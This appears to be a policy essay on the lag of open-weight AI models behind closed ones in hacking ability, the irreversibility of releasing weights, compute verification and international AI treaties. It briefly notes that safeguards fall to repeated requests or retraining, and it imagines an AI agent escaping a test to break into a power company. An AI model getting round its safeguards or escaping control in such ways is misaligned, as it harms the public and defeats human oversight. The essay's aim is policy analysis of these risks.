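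If the leading developer stopped, its rivals could take longer to catch up than their current pace suggests, because they would have less to copy. Rivals learn from leaders by reading published research, hiring experienced staff and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Published estimates of how far rivals trail do not separate copied progress from their own, so it is unclear how much they would slow down.

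### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by taking each open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

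The lag in hacking ability seems to be somewhat longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found that the leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar estimate from October. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which put it six to seven months behind. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

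AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) extends the comparison to December. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, the open-weight Kimi did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model from June, although neither completed the hardest network. In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models had made that spring, but by December one had. The table adds two earlier estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

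| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for the best model, 177 for the best American one |
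| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months, from June to November |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because the leading models improve so fast. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out. But in a joint American and British government test of hacking ability that July, it scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The lag in months is therefore useful for planning next year's defences, but assessing the threat of an attack this week requires the scores.

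All these estimates start from the day a closed model became available. Companies may have reached the same ability earlier with unreleased models, so the time between when an ability first appears and when it becomes freely available may be longer than the table shows.

### What three or seven months would mean

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026 and reserved its strongest hacking functions for vetted defenders. If an open-weight model matched those functions three to seven months later, attackers would have them between early December 2026 and early April 2027. OpenAI's filters would still work, but attackers could use the open-weight model instead.

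The value of the delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose they need one month to find the flaws that such a model can exploit and to write fixes, and that half of the remaining vulnerable systems then install the fixes every two months. With a lag of L months, the share still vulnerable when attackers catch up is

2^(−(L − 1)/2).

Of 10,000 vulnerable hospitals, water companies and businesses, 5,000 are still open to attack if an open-weight model arrives three months after the public release, and 1,250 if it arrives seven months after. A company can reduce these numbers by giving defenders early access. If defenders start two months before the public release and the open-weight model still arrives three months after it, they have five months, and 2,500 systems remain vulnerable.

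These invented figures leave out the fact that a fix can help attackers. It shows where the flaw was, and a model can use it to build an attack on anyone who has not yet updated. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Firefox browser in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. They gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and it built working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. So defenders also need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, whatever the lag between models.

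A delay of a few months helps less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but vaccines and hospital wards take much longer to provide. A seven-month lag that gives most businesses time to update their software might be too short to build any new protection against a disease.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

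The European Commission can order a developer to recall a model. The developer can comply by switching off access if the model is closed. If the model is open-weight, the developer can delete the official download, but copies on other people's computers will keep working. Anyone who has a copy can pass it on, so a government would have to find every copy to reverse the release.

The developer's safeguards are also easy to remove. Filters and bans stop working once people run the model on their own computers. Users can train the model not to refuse requests, though this is hardly necessary with some models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task in AISI's tests, but it complied after being asked again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in a SaferAI evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.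 On safety, it didn’t*.

A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would have drawbacks. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records to another company, and a business can rely on one without fearing that its supplier will change or withdraw it. Some safety research also requires the weights. But a developer can't correct a mistaken release of weights as it can with a closed model, which is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before weights are released.

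### How quickly the cost falls

A high price also limits who can use a dangerous ability, but only for a while. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score and less than fivefold two years later. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated that the cost falls five- to tenfold a year and attributed this to competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

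At these rates, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 after one year if prices fell 13-fold annually, or $200 if they fell fivefold. After two years, it would cost about $6 or $40. The cost of real attacks may not follow benchmarks so closely, because attackers also need to choose targets, repeat failed attempts and check results. Still, prices are already low. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking*, reports that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on the simulated networks cost about $42.

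A limit that holds only among the leading companies weakens as other developers build models with the same ability within months, and more people can then afford to use them. To prevent this, a limit would have to cover every developer able to build such a model, including those in rival states. Each state would also want to know that the others were complying.

### What states could check about each other

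States cannot inspect each other's models from outside, but training a leading model takes many specialised chips, large buildings and a lot of electricity.

| What to check | What exists today | What people have proposed | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and location | Sales figures, customs data, export licences | An international register of chips, and chips that prove roughly where they are | Smuggling, front companies, renting chips abroad, undeclared factories |
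| Large data centres | Satellite images, building permits, company announcements | Declared sites with inspections | Many small sites, or AI chips inside ordinary data centres |
| Power use | Grid records, visible power lines and cooling equipment, heat images | Shared meters at declared sites | Private generators, or a site beside a factory that uses a lot of power |
| Type of computation | Logs that companies and cloud providers keep for themselves | Tamper-resistant records on chips, and inspectors who repeat samples of the work | Unregistered chips, false records, training disguised as ordinary use |

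Outsiders already know a fair amount about where chips go. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. These figures are a research group's estimates, and no government is required to confirm them.

Proposals for proving a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can correctly respond to, and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make it seem closer without extracting the secret key that identifies the chip and putting it in a machine near the server.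 The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring location checks for exported AI chips.

Very large data centres are the easiest item to verify, because they take years to build and satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest sites has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But satellite images and electricity readings do not show whether a data centre's chips are training a dangerous model or answering students' questions.

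Checking the computation would settle that, but it is the least developed of the four. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are processing. An inspector would collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show which training run had produced them. A sample of 300 chips would very probably expose a run that used 1 percent of the registered chips, but no sample would expose a run on unregistered ones.

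Inspectors could also check network traffic for signs of training, because thousands of chips that train one model together exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers work in small groups. This difference is shrinking, since in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like ordinary use.

Even a small amount of computing capacity missing from the register could matter after a few years. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a state hides 1 percent of new capacity and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the 1 percent hidden two years from now could do as much training as about 56 percent of the capacity added today (1 × 2.5² × 3²).

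### Why abilities are harder to count than warheads

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The two countries exchanged data about their missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

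Counting warheads worked because they are physical objects that require scarce material, can be in only one place and can't be copied like a file. Two inspectors looking at the same missile would count the same number. But an AI model's test score would depend on the prompts, tools and computing budget the inspector used. Further training, which satellites can't detect, could make the score out of date a week later. The inspector might also never see the most dangerous model, since its weights fit on a few hard drives.

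Warheads also have no civilian use, so a treaty can limit them without disturbing the rest of the economy, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may also be used to develop medicines. Inspecting it could expose trade secrets and military work, and there is no simple equivalent of the cover that hides a warhead's design from inspectors. A method of confirming a fact about a training run without revealing the model's weights would come close, but both sides would have to trust the equipment.

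The treaty's count was also inexact, since it treated each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. The negotiators accepted a rough rule that both countries could check, and training compute could serve as a similar measure in an AI treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, recommends a compute threshold above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance.

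New START also shows that good verification is not enough to sustain a treaty. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

Unlike the bomber rule, which stayed equally inexact from year to year, a compute limit becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls by a mean of about 60-fold a year and a median of about 16-fold. The gap between the two figures shows how uncertain they are. The analysis also leaves out many closed models because their training compute is unknown, which could make the decline look steeper than it was.

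The following table starts with a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, the threshold in California's law. It assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | About 29,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 1,070 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^22 | About 7 |

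With cooling, 29,000 chips might draw 40 megawatts, about as much as 35,000 American homes, and an inspector would easily notice them. Seven chips would draw about as much as a few electric kettles. The 16-fold yearly rate probably would not last three years for a single level of ability, because costs fall more slowly over time and gains in training efficiency may slow too. But even at threefold a year, a run that once needed a giant data centre would fit into a medium-sized one.

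The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* therefore calls for a procedure to lower the compute threshold over time. That would keep the limit tied to the same ability, but inspectors would have to cover more and smaller sites each year, eventually including universities and ordinary businesses. Such a treaty would be most effective in its first years. It could slow the spread of an ability while governments prepared for it, but it probably couldn't prevent that spread permanently.

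The decline might also be slower under a treaty. These estimates describe how quickly others catch up with a leader, partly by copying its model, and there would be no such model to copy if nobody were allowed to train it.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 200 prominent people in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international red lines and have them in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The agreement would build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and would hold all advanced developers to shared thresholds.

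The signatories did not specify the red lines, which let people with different priorities sign. Some critics objected that choosing the lines was the whole difficulty. A list of exact thresholds would have lost signatures, but setting a deadline for an agreement without specifying its content gave governments little to negotiate about.

With less than a month left, governments have not reached such an agreement, though some have taken up the idea. In early September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Later that month, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release. According to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026), they also want UN members to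 consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

That proposal covers several things a red line needs, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, so most leading developers are outside the signatories' control. The signatories still have some influence because they include large markets for AI products and the Netherlands, home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced chips. Britain may still join a similar effort, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global agreement during its G20 presidency.

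At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). Even if states meet that timetable, the framework will arrive almost eleven months after the deadline in the Global Call, and it may not contain any red lines.

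### What the United States and China have agreed

An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the leading developers. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen.

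The results of the November meeting are less clear. China's account included the principle that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

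An unwritten agreement can still influence what officials do, but each side can later remember it differently. "Human control" could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person can switch the system off. None of the reported commitments specifies an ability that AI systems must not have, or a way for either country to check that the other is complying.

The incident channel may be the most useful result. If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily mistake it for a deliberate attack. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, and neither country would have to slow down or admit inspectors to provide one. Regular incident reports could also give the two governments some practice in exchanging information before they attempted anything harder.

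### Whether verified limits are worth attempting

Supporters of verified limits argue that states can start with what they can already see. Frontier training still takes place in a small number of enormous data centres, and only a few companies can make the chips. Verification only has to catch violations large enough to overturn the balance between the parties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* takes this approach by proposing a treaty focused on the largest training runs. The argument is persuasive for limits on the next frontier model, but much weaker for limits on an ability that open-weight models already have.

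Some opponents reject international limits in principle. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Others worry that a limit would help their rivals. An American critic can point out that a cap on computing power would most hurt the country that has 72 percent of it, and that a secretive government could cheat more easily than one with a free press. A Chinese critic can reply that a freeze on new abilities would make the American lead permanent. The two objections can't both be right about the same treaty, but each country may believe its own and refuse to sign.

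Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that restricting the hacking ability of a single company's model no longer achieves much, because freely available models have come so close to the leading ones. He supports a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that organisations should prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

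In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they think people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects society more than the models' abilities will. If they are right, institutions have more time to adapt than we would expect from benchmark scores, and governments should use that time to reform them.

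Resilience has a practical advantage over a treaty because a country can start building it alone. A hospital with secure software is better protected against attacks by an American model, a Chinese model or a human criminal, and nobody has to verify what a rival is doing. Resilience also makes mistakes about thresholds less harmful. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. Better software security is useful whether governments act early or wait.

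This approach had an early test in October 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious software flaws that became known as "Black October", and sees the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working. Two of the flaws were in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites. Security researchers had found them with AI's help, and PHP's developers rushed out fixes. Organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

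This is encouraging, but the defenders had found the flaws first, which is less likely if attackers have equally good models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) predicts that AI with advanced hacking skills will "almost certainly" become available worldwide, and calls for equipping trusted defenders during the current lead. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that plan because it sells the tools. The paper acknowledges that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not operate such models themselves, and proposes to reach them through security firms and other intermediaries.

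Resilience also offers less protection against some of the dangers that led companies to set thresholds. Better software won't stop an engineered disease, and preparing for one takes years. If a model escaped human control, people might have to defend themselves against a system that found new weaknesses faster than they could repair them. For these dangers, a limit that holds for only a year or two could still be valuable if governments use the time to work on vaccines, detection and better ways to control the models.
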